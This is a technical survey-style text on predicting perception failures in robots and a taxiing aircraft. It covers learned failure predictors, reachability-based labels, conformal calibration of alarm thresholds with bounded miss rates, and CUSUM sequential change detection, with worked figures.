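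*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) argues that detecting a wrong output is often much easier than finding the right one. A second model may therefore be able to predict errors that the perception module couldn't be trained to avoid. For example, it can learn that glare usually ruins the estimate without learning where the centreline is behind the glare. It can also use features that would be hard to build into the perception module. Some vision programs don't learn from data at all, so they can't be trained to avoid their errors.

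The predictor combined the same 14 standard image measurements, such as colour and texture, to predict failures of several unrelated vision systems. For a robot that labelled each pixel as grass, asphalt and so on, it picked out images with strong shadows or bad exposure. When the vision systems skipped the images the predictor rated worst, they made fewer decisions but more accurate ones.

### Where the labels come from

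Zhang and colleagues could use image collections that came with correct answers, but a robot has to produce its own. The most direct way is to carry a better sensor while collecting training data. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) did this with a small wheeled robot that detected obstacles with a pair of ordinary cameras, adding a Kinect depth camera as the reference. For each point on a grid ahead of the robot, a program compared the cameras' result, obstacle or clear ground, with the Kinect's. It then cut out the image patch around that point and labelled it as a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false obstacle or a missed obstacle.

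One robot with the expensive sensor can collect the data for a whole fleet. But strong sunlight interferes with a Kinect, so outdoor labels were available only when there was little sunlight, and the predictor had few or no examples of failures in full sun.

A robot can also check afterwards whether its estimates agree with each other. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) estimates a camera's position while building a map of points around it. From these, it can calculate where each point should appear in the image. The distance between that location and where it found the point is the reprojection error. A large error suggests that part of the image is unreliable, perhaps because it shows a reflection. *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) trained a network on these errors to mark the unreliable regions of an image.

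If the estimated position is wrong, so are the labels. The paper therefore compares the estimate with a position from lidar and discards frames where the two disagree too much. This keeps bad labels out, but it also removes the worst tracking failures from the training data.

In a simulator, the true state is always available and crashes do no damage. The designer can generate as many labelled failures as computing time allows, but only in conditions that the simulator reproduces well. For the taxiing aircraft, the designer could use simulated rain to produce most of the data and a few real test runs with a precise GPS receiver to check it.

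### Early results on robots

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, tested a failure predictor on a small drone that flew through forest at 1.5 m/s. The drone estimated distances with a single forward camera, and its planner chose among 78 possible paths, each 5 m long. Each image was labelled with the share of paths that the single-camera system correctly classified as clear or blocked, using a stereo camera on data-collection flights as the reference. The predictor received the image and its optical flow, which is the movement of each part of the picture between frames. The researchers used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation, and kept continuous stretches of video together.

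A test compared the predictor with the perception module's own uncertainty by discarding the images that each rated least reliable and measuring the error on the rest. The predictor did better, although it used only the module's input, not its output. With a much less accurate module, the module's own uncertainty was hardly better than chance, but the predictor was still useful.

When the predicted failure probability was above 0.5 in flight, the drone moved for 3 s without rotating, so that the camera got a different and steadier view. With this system the drone flew more than 1,000 m on average before the pilot had to intervene. This result is partly due to the manoeuvres, which Daftry and colleagues designed by hand for failures they already knew about, such as sudden rotation and bad exposure.

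IV-SLAM takes fewer points from image regions that the network marks as unreliable, and gives those points less weight in the position estimate, but it doesn't raise an alarm. On a campus with reflections, glare and moving shadows, the mean distance between tracking failures rose from 357 m to 621 m, and the position error fell by more than a third. The campus data covered a little over 7 km, including the part used for training, so these distances correspond to at most about 20 failures without the network and 11 with it. The size of the improvement is therefore quite uncertain.

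A failure predictor helps little when perception already works well. On KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, the average position error was 0.77% with or without the network. On EuRoC, recorded from a small drone, the error fell from 5.64% to 4.74%, but about 70% of that improvement came from one difficult flight out of 11.

### Predicting failures of the whole loop

All these predictors learn to recognise perception errors, many of which do no harm. A designer might prefer to predict crashes directly. *Competence-Aware Path Planning* takes up the difficulty: *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes learning this from images as intractable, because robots crash too rarely to supply enough examples. It splits the problem in two:

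$$p(f \mid z) = \int p(f \mid \phi)\, p(\phi \mid z)\, d\phi.$$

Here $f$ is a navigation failure, $z$ is the image, and $\phi$ is the set of features that an introspective model extracts from the image. The model can learn from perception errors, which are plentiful, so much less has to be learned from the rare navigation failures.

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, get their crashes from a simulator instead. Their aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and steers by TaxiNet's estimates. Let $B$ be the distance from the centreline at which it counts as off the runway, and $p(\tau)$ its distance from the centreline after $\tau$ seconds under the camera-based controller. Each starting state $x$ gets the value

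$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 8\ \text{s}} \bigl(B - |p(\tau)|\bigr).$$

If $V(x) \le 0$, the aircraft leaves the runway within eight seconds, and the image from that state gets the label "failure". The set of all such states is called the backward reachable tube.

Simulating a separate run from every state would take too long. The method, from *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), has three steps:

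1. Render the camera image at every point on a grid of about a million states, which cover distance from the centreline, position along the runway and heading.
2. Run the network and controller once on each image and record the steering command.
3. Use the commands and the aircraft's dynamics to compute $V$ backwards in time from the runway edge.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) replaces the grid with a neural network that covers several weather and lighting conditions at once. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days for a million separate runs.

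The resulting labels differ from labels based on perception error, because the aircraft recovered from some states with large errors but ran off the runway from others with small errors. One starting state was dangerous in the morning because the network steered by a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to show up, and the aircraft stayed on the runway.

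Gupta and colleagues computed tubes for three airports, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They drew 240,000 labelled images from these and trained an image classifier in about an hour. For the test, they used late afternoon at the same airports and at two new ones. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the experiment with their new labels. Under overcast skies, the two classifiers performed as follows, where "caught" is the share of failure images flagged and "correct" is the share of all images classified correctly:

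| Airport | In training | 2023: caught / correct | 2024: caught / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMWH | Yes | 92.2% / 97.0% | 96.5% / 96.9% |
| KATL | Yes | 95.9% / 98.0% | 99.2% / 98.8% |
| PAEI | Yes | 93.7% / 98.0% | 97.7% / 99.0% |
| KEWR | No | 94.2% / 96.7% | 96.7% / 95.0% |
| KSFO | No | 90.6% / 90.6% | 99.7% / 82.1% |

The classifiers transferred well to KEWR (Newark) but less well to KSFO (San Francisco). There the first version missed almost a tenth of the failure images. The second missed hardly any, but more than one image in six was a false alarm. (These results use the ordinary cut-off of 50% probability.)

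The test images came from states across the whole runway, many with the aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which are easy to recognise as dangerous. A real aircraft spends most of its time near the centreline, where failures look less obvious, so the classifier could catch a smaller share of them in service. Near the edge, even perfect perception may not save the aircraft. An alarm from this classifier therefore doesn't show that perception has broken its error limit, or how much time is left. A designer could deal with the second problem by labelling only states from which the fallback can still succeed, and treating the rest as alarms that came too late.

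Most of the misses were at the boundary of the tube, where two nearly identical images can have different labels. An aircraft on its way off the runway stays inside the tube, so the classifier can still flag a later image, though that leaves less time to act. The system still processed 25 images a second with the classifier running, down from 33 without it. Slowing the aircraft slightly at each flagged image reduced the share of states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%.

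Gupta and colleagues report that their method identifies failures better than either disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet or labels based on perception error. They support this with maps showing which states each method marks as failures. The five versions agreed on wrong estimates in one region and disagreed in another where the aircraft was safe. The maps are persuasive, but readers can't tell how large the advantage is without miss rates and false-alarm rates for the other methods.

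The labels are also specific to one controller. If the designer changes the controller's settings or retrains the network, different states become dangerous and the designer has to repeat the calculation.

### Shared blind spots

A failure predictor learns from recorded failures, so it may miss a kind of failure that the recordings don't contain. The perception module is also likely to do badly on inputs that nobody foresaw. In the taxiing tests, yellow lines on one runway misled TaxiNet, and the classifier predicted these failures poorly because none of its training runways had yellow lines. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to familiar but difficult images, and leave unfamiliar ones to other techniques.

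One response is to give the predictor different features from those the perception module uses, as Daftry and colleagues did with optical flow. Their predictor flagged open ground, which it had not encountered in training, but they had no reference measurements during those flights and couldn't confirm that perception was failing there. In the yellow-line case, the classifier received more detail than TaxiNet, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels instead of a heavily reduced one. The extra detail didn't help, because a predictor can use additional information only if its training data show what that information means.

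Giving the predictor a different sensor should help more, as it does when a monitor compares redundant sources. The experiments with the wheeled robots don't test this, since they used the Kinect and the lidar only to make labels, and in service the predictor had the same cameras as the perception module. Rabiee and Biswas describe earlier work by Gurău and colleagues that adds the robot's location to the predictor's input. Such a predictor can raise an alarm at a corner where perception has failed before, even if the current image looks normal, but it has no such record for a new place.

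Rabiee and Biswas propose keeping a reference sensor on some machines in service so that the predictor can keep learning. This can remove a blind spot in the predictor after a failure has occurred there, but the first machine to encounter the blind spot gets no warning.

The predictor can also abstain when its answer is uncertain. The IVOA predictor processed each image patch 20 times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and measured uncertainty by the spread of the answers. When Rabiee and Biswas dropped the most uncertain 30% of patches, average accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points to more than 96%. The predictor must therefore have been right on roughly three quarters of the patches they dropped.

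However, a safety monitor can't just drop an image. When it abstains, the machine has to respond as if to an alarm, and if it abstained on anything like 30% of images, the machine would hardly ever move. This result is also weak evidence about blind spots, because the test runs covered the same types of terrain as the training runs. An out-of-distribution score could trigger the abstention instead, but it would raise its own false alarms on harmless changes.

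### Monitors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model is trained on a great many images paired with text, so it may recognise conditions missing from the designer's recordings, such as a flooded runway. The monitor sends the model the camera image and a written question, such as whether anything in the scene could be mistaken for the centreline, and uses the answer to decide whether to raise an alarm.

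A model that recognises a hazard may still be unable to measure its effect on perception. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that training on images and text gives models broad knowledge of objects and their attributes, but doesn't directly determine how accurately a robot using such a model will locate its target. Similarly, a model might correctly describe a runway as wet and full of glare but be unable to tell whether the position estimate is off by 1 m or 3 m. The designer therefore still needs labelled failures to test the model's answers against.

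Response time is the other difficulty. Suppose the model starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last one. If a violation begins just after the model takes an image, the model must finish processing that image and then process the next one before it can detect the violation, so the worst-case delay is twice the response time. In the taxiing example at 5 m/s, the alarm had to come within 3.3 s of the start of the violation, so the model would have to respond within about 1.6 s. At 7 m/s, with the same allowance for confirming the alarm and braking, it would have to respond within 0.2 s. Both limits assume that the model can detect the violation from the first image taken after it begins.

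A slower model could still check for gradual changes, such as approaching rain, and lower the aircraft's speed limit in advance, while a faster monitor checks every image. Gao and colleagues describe a similar split in robots, where slow planning and fast corrections can work together as long as their outputs stay consistent.

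## Choosing an alarm threshold with a bounded miss rate

An out-of-distribution detector or a failure predictor gives each image a score, and the designer has to decide how high a score raises an alarm. Tests on recorded runs show how often each threshold would have missed a violation. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates predictions on held-out examples, can also bound the miss rate on future runs. It works with any score, even a poor one.

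### Frames and runs

If a designer pools every image on which the perception error exceeded its limit and picks a threshold that catches 90% of them, the alarm can still be late in every run. Suppose each run's violation lasts ten seconds, or 100 images at ten a second, and the score stays low for the first second. The threshold then misses only the first ten images of each violation, but the alarm always comes a second late. Pooling images also gives long violations more weight. If nine runs each contain 200 bad images, all caught, and a tenth contains 20, all missed, the miss rate is about 1% of images but 10% of runs.

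Conformal prediction requires exchangeable examples, meaning every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. One image from a new run can meet this condition, but successive images depend on each other, so a guarantee for each image doesn't extend to the whole sequence. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) give a per-image guarantee for a taxiing aircraft. Their method predicts a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. If that probability is 99% and errors are independent, the sets for 100 images all contain the true position only 37% of the time. *SentryVLA* (2026) states the same limit for its guarantee for robot arms.

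The designer could compensate by making each check stricter, but longer runs would then need lower thresholds, which cause more false alarms. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) avoids this by calibrating after combining the time steps, although that makes the prediction harder.

### The score at the first violation

Sinha and colleagues solve the problem with one number per run. Since their safety proof needs an alarm by the first violation, only the score at that moment matters for calibration. Scores within a run are correlated, but the runs are independent of one another, and so are these first-violation scores. The procedure is:

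1. Record runs as for testing a score, in the conditions expected in service.
2. For each run that breaks the error limit, note the score at the first violation. Runs without a violation contribute nothing.
3. Sort the $M$ scores and choose a whole number $k$ so that $k/(M+1)$ is no more than the tolerated miss rate.
4. In service, raise an alarm when the score reaches the $k$-th lowest recorded value.

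Suppose the recordings contain 49 first violations. A new run in the same conditions adds a 50th score, which is equally likely to have any rank among the 50. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest recorded score, the new score has a 5 in 50 chance of falling below it, because it would have to be one of the five lowest of the 50. The monitor therefore misses at most 10% of violations. The true rate may be lower, because an earlier image in the run may already have triggered the alarm.

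With nine recorded violations, the lowest usable threshold is the lowest recorded score, and a new violation's score falls below it with probability 1 in 10. The recordings don't show how much lower the threshold would have to be to catch more violations, so only a monitor that always raises an alarm could guarantee a miss rate below 10%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of $\epsilon$ requires at least $1/\epsilon - 1$ violations, which is 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

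The underlying algorithm comes from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which uses it for single decisions, such as whether to warn a driver that another car will come too close. The paper also proves that too few violations lead to false alarms. If a rule uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of $\epsilon$ from $M$ violations, it must raise an alarm in at least $1-(M+1)\epsilon$ of safe situations. For nine violations and a 5% miss rate, the minimum is half.

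### The bound and the shift between calibration and service

The bound that Sinha and colleagues prove is

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{M+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

Here $\delta$ is the designer's tolerance, and $1/(M+1)$ allows for rounding, because ranks are whole numbers. With 49 violations and $\delta$ at 10%, these two terms total 12%, although the rank argument gives 10% because a tenth of 50 is a whole number. The last term is the total variation distance between $P$ and $P'$, the distributions of the state, the estimate and the score at the first violation. $P$ is the distribution in calibration, and $P'$ is the one in service.

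Suppose the calibration runs had no fog, but fog causes one in five violations in service. The distance can then be as large as 0.2, which raises a 10% bound to 30%. The new bound is close to the worst case, because a monitor that missed every violation in fog and 10% of the others would miss 28% overall. The designer can't calculate the distance in advance, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be tightly bounded without further assumptions.

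One sentence in their paper wrongly gives the probability of a timely warning as "at least" $\delta + 1/(M+1)$. The lemma and its proof show that this expression is an upper bound on the probability of a missed detection, so a 10% bound means a timely warning for at least 90% of violations.

The controller can also cause a shift, because it affects where the aircraft is when perception fails. Sinha and colleagues therefore calibrate with the same controller they use in service, but with their true-state supervisor in place of the monitor. They conclude that the shift term is zero if the weather distribution is also the same.

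The miss rate under $P'$ may exceed the bound, because $P'$ includes only runs with no alarm before the violation, and scores in those runs are probably lower than average. Suppose 100 runs would break the limit without intervention, and the monitor stops 60 of them early and misses ten. It has missed 10% of the 100, but 25% of the 40 in which a violation occurred before the aircraft was stopped. The rank argument still guarantees the 10%, and the safety proof needs only that, because the fallback keeps an aircraft safe when it starts early.

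### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in X-Plane 11 with the network trained on 40,000 clear-morning images, using the autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score. Every run began in clear weather. In a third of the runs, on average, one of seven conditions, such as darkness, rain, motion blur or snow on the tarmac, set in after 13 to 19 s and took 5 s to reach full severity. That severity ranged from barely noticeable to almost no visibility.

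They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 new runs from the same mixture of conditions for the test. Their results, some of which they plot without listing exact values, were:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Missed violations | Below the bound at every tolerance |
| Runs stopped although no violation ever occurred | Near zero for tolerances down to 5% |
| Aircraft that left the runway, at a 10% tolerance | None |
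| Stopped runs that would otherwise have failed, at a 10% tolerance | Over 80% |

These results rest on few violations. Only about a third of the 100 calibration runs had bad weather, and the mildest of it may not have caused violations. If there were about 30 violations, the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee would be about 3%.

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that calibration needed far fewer samples than training. This comparison slightly overstates the saving, because each calibration sample is a whole taxi run with a reference position. Still, the number of violations needed for calibration depends only on the guaranteed miss rate, so a larger network would not need more.

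### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. If the score were unrelated to the perception error, about 90% of ordinary images would also score above the fifth-lowest of 49 violation scores. The aircraft would stop almost immediately on every run, and the miss-rate bound would still hold. The experiment had a low false-alarm rate because the score suited the simulated weather well.

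The bound also limits only the average miss rate over all kinds of violation. If 90% of violations happen in rain and 10% in snow, a monitor that misses 5% of those in rain and 55% of those in snow still has an average miss rate of 10%. A designer could calibrate a separate threshold for each condition, but each threshold would need its own set of violations, and the monitor would have to detect which condition it was in.

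The average also covers all the sets of calibration runs the designer might have collected. A particular set of 49 violations may happen to include few low scores, which makes the threshold too high. With the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, the true miss rate has up to a 45% chance of being above 10% and up to a 12% chance of being above 15%.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a way to deal with this last problem, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks a stricter rank so that the error rate stays below its limit with high probability. For 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold has to be the second-lowest of the 49 scores. The minimum number of violations needed to set a threshold rises from nine to 29. Luo and colleagues suggest that guarantees of this kind need many more violations, but their formula,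 which gives 150 for the same case, uses a general inequality that is loose when the miss rate is low.

Misses can also be correlated. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but it may matter to a company with a large fleet. With correlated misses, a 10% miss rate could mean that in one storm out of ten, every aircraft at the airport fails to detect its violation. On two sets of real driving data, Luo and colleagues found that misses were not highly correlated.

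The argument covers only the first violation in a run. If the system switched back to the camera after an alarm, a second violation would need a separate analysis.

### Later methods

Several recent methods use a similar rank argument to bound false alarms instead. The simplest version, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), takes the highest score from each successful calibration run. With 99 such runs and a threshold at the fifth-highest of these maxima, a new successful run triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lets the threshold vary during the run, which helps if scores normally rise and fall as a task progresses. These methods don't need recordings of failures, but they don't bound the miss rate.

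The threshold's rank among the calibration scores has to account for the new run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction, so it describes its error rate as approximate. The difference can be large in small samples. For example, 95% of 20 calibration scores are at or below the second-highest, but a new score exceeds that value with probability 2 in 21, or about 9.5%, rather than 5%.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bounds both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. It monitors robot arms controlled by models that turn images and written instructions into movements. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes no later than the failure. For each possible threshold, a statistical test checks whether the calibration runs support both targets. If no threshold passes, the method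 selects none, and the designer learns before deployment that the score isn't good enough.

They repeated the experiment on 14 divisions of the data into familiar and new tasks. The method abstained on four to seven divisions, depending on the targets. On all the others, it met both targets for familiar tasks. For new tasks, it met the false-alarm target on 40% to 86% of those divisions and the miss target on 57% to 90%. Two methods that calibrate only false alarms met their target for new tasks on at most 21% of divisions. Part of that gap may come from abstention, which probably removes the hardest divisions. These percentages are rough because there were so few experiments.

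With both rates bounded, the designer can also work out how many alarms will be real. If a share $\pi$ of runs contains a failure, the monitor catches at least a share $\beta$ of them, and it raises false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of the other runs, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Suppose the detector raises an alarm in at least $\beta = 90\%$ of runs with a violation and at most $\alpha = 5\%$ of runs without one. If a third of runs contain a violation, as in a test designed to produce them, at least 90% of alarms are real. If only one run in 1,000 contains a violation, the guaranteed share of real alarms drops to 1.8%.

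Other methods change what counts as a miss. The rank argument works for any number that depends on a single run, so the designer can replace the score at the first violation with another number. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) requires an alert at least 0.25 s before an aircraft exceeds a safety limit, and calibrates its monitor on 50 unsafe runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* uses the frame that is hardest to recognise in each run, so that the threshold catches every relevant frame in most runs. A designer who has proved that the fallback can start late could use the highest score between the first violation and the latest acceptable alarm. That score is never lower than the score at the first violation, so the threshold can be at least as high for the same miss rate, which can't increase false alarms.

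None of these methods guarantees its error rates after an unknown shift from the calibration conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits its false-alarm bound to runs without such a shift. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear and sensor drift can also cause a shift, and recommends adapting or refitting the thresholds during long deployments. Recalibration needs relatively little data, since Luo and colleagues used about 50 unsafe examples in most of their experiments. But for the taxiing aircraft, those examples must include violations of the error limit in the new weather, recorded with a reference measurement of the aircraft's true position.

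## Trading detection delay against false alarms

At 20 frames a second, a monitor checks 72 million images in 1,000 hours. If it judges each image separately and may raise only one false alarm in that time, the chance that a normal image exceeds the threshold must be at most 1 in 72 million. For Gaussian scores, that puts the threshold 5.6 standard deviations above the normal average. The monitor would then take more than four minutes on average to detect a violation that raised the average score by two standard deviations, although the change would be obvious within a second on a plot of the scores.

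Sequential change detection adds up the evidence from successive observations. It grew out of factory quality control, where Walter Shewhart's charts of the 1920s and 1930s compared each measurement with a fixed limit.

### Page's cumulative sum

Suppose the scores follow a distribution with density $f_0$ in normal conditions and $f_1$ after perception fails. The log-likelihood ratio of a score $s_n$,

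$$Z_n = \ln \frac{f_1(s_n)}{f_0(s_n)},$$

is positive if the score is more typical of failure and negative if it is more typical of normal conditions. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding these values up and resetting the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $a$. Without the reset, hours of normal driving would build up a large negative sum, which evidence of a failure would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

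For Gaussian scores, let $x_n$ be the score in standard deviations above its normal average, and suppose a failure raises the average by $\delta$. Then $Z_n = \delta x_n - \delta^2/2$. With $\delta = 1$, each frame adds $x_n - 0.5$. Scores of 0.2, −1.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9.

### The shortest possible delay

In 1971, Gary Lorden turned the choice of rule into a precise problem (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). He measured false alarms by the mean time to a false alarm when nothing ever changes, and required it to be at least $\gamma$ frames. He measured delay by its average in the worst case, where both the moment of the change and the scores before it are the least favourable. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the sum is zero.

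A threshold of $a = \ln\gamma$ meets the false-alarm requirement. In normal conditions, the likelihood ratio of all the scores from a fixed frame onwards has a probability of at most $1/\gamma$ of ever reaching $\gamma$. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new likelihood ratio at every frame and raising the alarm when any of them reaches $\gamma$. Lorden proved that this combined rule runs for at least $\gamma$ frames on average before a false alarm.

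After the change, the sum rises on average by

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\ln\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}\right]$$

per frame. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information that each frame carries about the change, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It has to rise to $\ln\gamma$, so

$$\text{delay in frames} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{I}.$$

Lorden also proved that, to a first approximation, no other rule can do better than this when $\gamma$ is large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every $\gamma$, if the threshold is set so that the mean time to a false alarm equals $\gamma$.

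According to the tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Moustakides showed that Lorden's worst case corresponds to an adversary who watches the scores and picks the worst moment for the change. That may seem too pessimistic for a cause such as rain, whose timing doesn't depend on the scores. Moshe Pollak's milder measure averages over the earlier scores, but for CUSUM the two measures give the same delay.

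### Delay at 20 frames a second

One false alarm per 1,000 hours at 20 frames a second gives $\gamma = 72$ million and $\ln\gamma = 18.1$. For Gaussian scores, $I = \delta^2/2$. If the frames are independent, the delays are:

| Shift in the average score | Information per frame (nats) | Frames needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 9 | 0.45 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 36 | 1.8 s |
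| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 145 | 7.2 s |

The taxiing aircraft's response deadline was 4.1 s, and switching to the brakes takes 0.3 s, which leaves 3.8 s for detection. The half second allowed earlier for confirming an alarm isn't needed here, because adding up the evidence already confirms it. The two larger shifts are detected within 3.8 s, but the half-deviation shift isn't.

Halving the shift quadruples the delay, but allowing more false alarms shortens it only a little. Detecting the shift of one standard deviation still takes 1.1 s with one false alarm an hour instead of one per 1,000 hours. A better score therefore reduces the delay much more than a looser threshold does.

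These delays are averages, but the deadline applies to every violation. For the one-deviation shift, slightly under 1% of alarms would come later than 3.8 s, even though the average delay is 1.8 s. For shifts barely large enough for the monitor to detect in time, many more alarms would be late.

A designer who uses CUSUM needs a separate proof that the fallback can safely start late, because Sinha and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a rule that waits for several frames.

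### Correlated frames

An aircraft moving at 5 m/s travels only 25 cm between frames when the camera takes 20 frames a second. Successive images show almost the same stretch of runway in the same light, so their scores tend to be high or low together.

If only two frames a second carry new information, 1,000 hours contain 7.2 million informative frames, and $\ln\gamma$ is 15.8. Detecting the one-deviation shift then takes 32 informative frames, or about 16 s. The half-deviation shift takes about a minute, and even the two-deviation shift takes 3.9 s, just over the limit. The taxiing aircraft would be off the runway long before the monitor detected a one-deviation shift. Allowing one false alarm an hour would only reduce the 16 s to 9 s.

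It doesn't take extreme correlation to lose this much. If each score depends on the one before it with correlation $\rho$, and on nothing earlier, the information per frame after a lasting shift is

$$I = \frac{\delta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.82 between consecutive frames reduces the information to a tenth, and 0.95 reduces it to about a fortieth. A faster camera doesn't help much, because frames taken closer together are even more alike.

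A designer who ignores the correlation may never notice the longer delay, because the monitor raises frequent false alarms first. Suppose every score repeats ten times before a new one arrives, and the monitor adds all ten as if they were independent. A CUSUM designed for one false alarm per 1,000 hours would then raise one roughly every 12 seconds. Designers usually respond by raising the threshold until the false alarms stop, which brings back the long delay.

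*Quickest Change Detection* describes a result by Tze Leung Lai for correlated scores, which replaces $Z_n$ with the log-likelihood ratio of each score given all the earlier ones. The delay is still about $\ln\gamma/I$, but $I$ is now the new information in each frame. The designer therefore has to either model how the scores depend on each other, both in normal conditions and after a failure, or use fewer frames.

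By the same formula, the score must supply at least 4 to 5 nats of new information per second to meet the 3.8 s limit at this false-alarm rate. A designer can estimate the score's information rate from recorded runs before building the monitor. Combining several measurements can raise it, as long as they don't all repeat the same information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for when a language model starts making things up, combines 33 measurements and estimates about 3.5 nats per token (a token is a word or part of a word). That estimate treats the measurements as independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

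### Voting and moving averages

Engineers often use simpler rules. An m-of-n vote raises an alarm if at least $m$ of the last $n$ scores exceed a threshold, and a moving average raises an alarm if the mean of the last $n$ scores exceeds a threshold. The table compares these rules with CUSUM for independent frames, with each threshold set to give one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The CUSUM delays are slightly shorter than those given earlier because the earlier threshold, $\ln\gamma$, is a little higher than necessary. For the one-deviation shift, a threshold of about 16.2 is enough. All the figures are approximate.

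| Rule | 2 deviations | 1 deviation | 0.5 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for the actual shift | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 6 s |
| CUSUM designed for 1 deviation | 0.6 s | 1.6 s | 15 s |
| Moving average over 2 s | 0.9 s | 1.7 s | 35 s |
| Moving average over 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 16 s | 30 min |
| 8 of the last 10 frames | 0.8 s | 50 s | 90 min |
| Single frame | 4 min | 5 h | 65 h |

A moving average detects a shift nearly as fast as CUSUM if its window suits the size of the shift. The two-second window works well for a shift of one standard deviation, but takes twice as long as the best rule to detect a shift of two. The half-second window is fast for a shift of two standard deviations but much too slow for anything smaller. CUSUM works better when the shift isn't the size the designer expected, because its reset in effect adjusts the window to the shift.

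Voting discards information because it counts a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. For eight of ten scores to exceed the threshold rarely enough in normal conditions, the threshold has to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If the average then rises by one standard deviation, only 31% of scores exceed the threshold, so eight of ten is still unusual. However, voting does prevent a single extreme score from triggering the alarm.

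Correlated frames hurt voting even more than they hurt CUSUM. If every score repeats ten times, one high score supplies all the votes, and the 8-of-10 rule raises a false alarm about every seven seconds. Ten frames at 20 frames a second cover only half a second, so the ten votes may effectively repeat one measurement.

### When the failure is not known in advance

So far, we have assumed that the designer knows how a failure changes the scores, which is unrealistic for an aircraft that may meet rain, glare or a cracked lens. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe Lorden's solution, which computes the sum for every possible size of shift and every possible starting frame and uses the largest. For large $\gamma$, its delay is about the same as if the designer had known the shift. Its drawback is computing time, because in general the sum has no simple update like Page's and the method has to go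 back over all past scores. Lai's version uses only a window of recent scores.

Running two or three CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different shift, takes less computation. With two, each may raise only half as many false alarms, which adds $\ln 2$, or 0.7 nats, to the threshold. For a one-standard-deviation shift, this adds less than a tenth of a second to the detection delay if the frames are independent.

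Parallel CUSUMs also help with brief faults. Suppose glare raises the score by five standard deviations for three frames. A CUSUM designed for a one-deviation shift adds 4.5 per frame and reaches 13.5, which is below its threshold of 16.2. One designed for a four-deviation shift adds 12 per frame and raises the alarm at the second frame. Both may still miss a small, brief fault. A one-deviation fault that lasts a second adds only about 10 to the first CUSUM's sum, which then falls back to zero within the next second or so. The designer then has to show that a fault too brief to detect is also too brief to take the aircraft out of the region where the fallback works.

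A lens that gets dirtier over several weeks is an easier case than it looks, as long as the monitor keeps comparing scores with the original normal average. A small shift that lasts makes a chance alarm much more likely. For a CUSUM designed for one deviation, the mean time to an alarm changes as follows:

| Lasting shift | Mean time to an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 h |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 48 h |
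| 0.2 standard deviations | 2.6 h |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 11 min |

The monitor would therefore probably raise an alarm while the lens was still only slightly dirty. If it kept updating its normal average from recent frames, it would come to treat the dirt as normal and might never raise one. (*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies the deliberate version of this problem, in which the change becomes fainter as the limit on false alarms gets stricter.)

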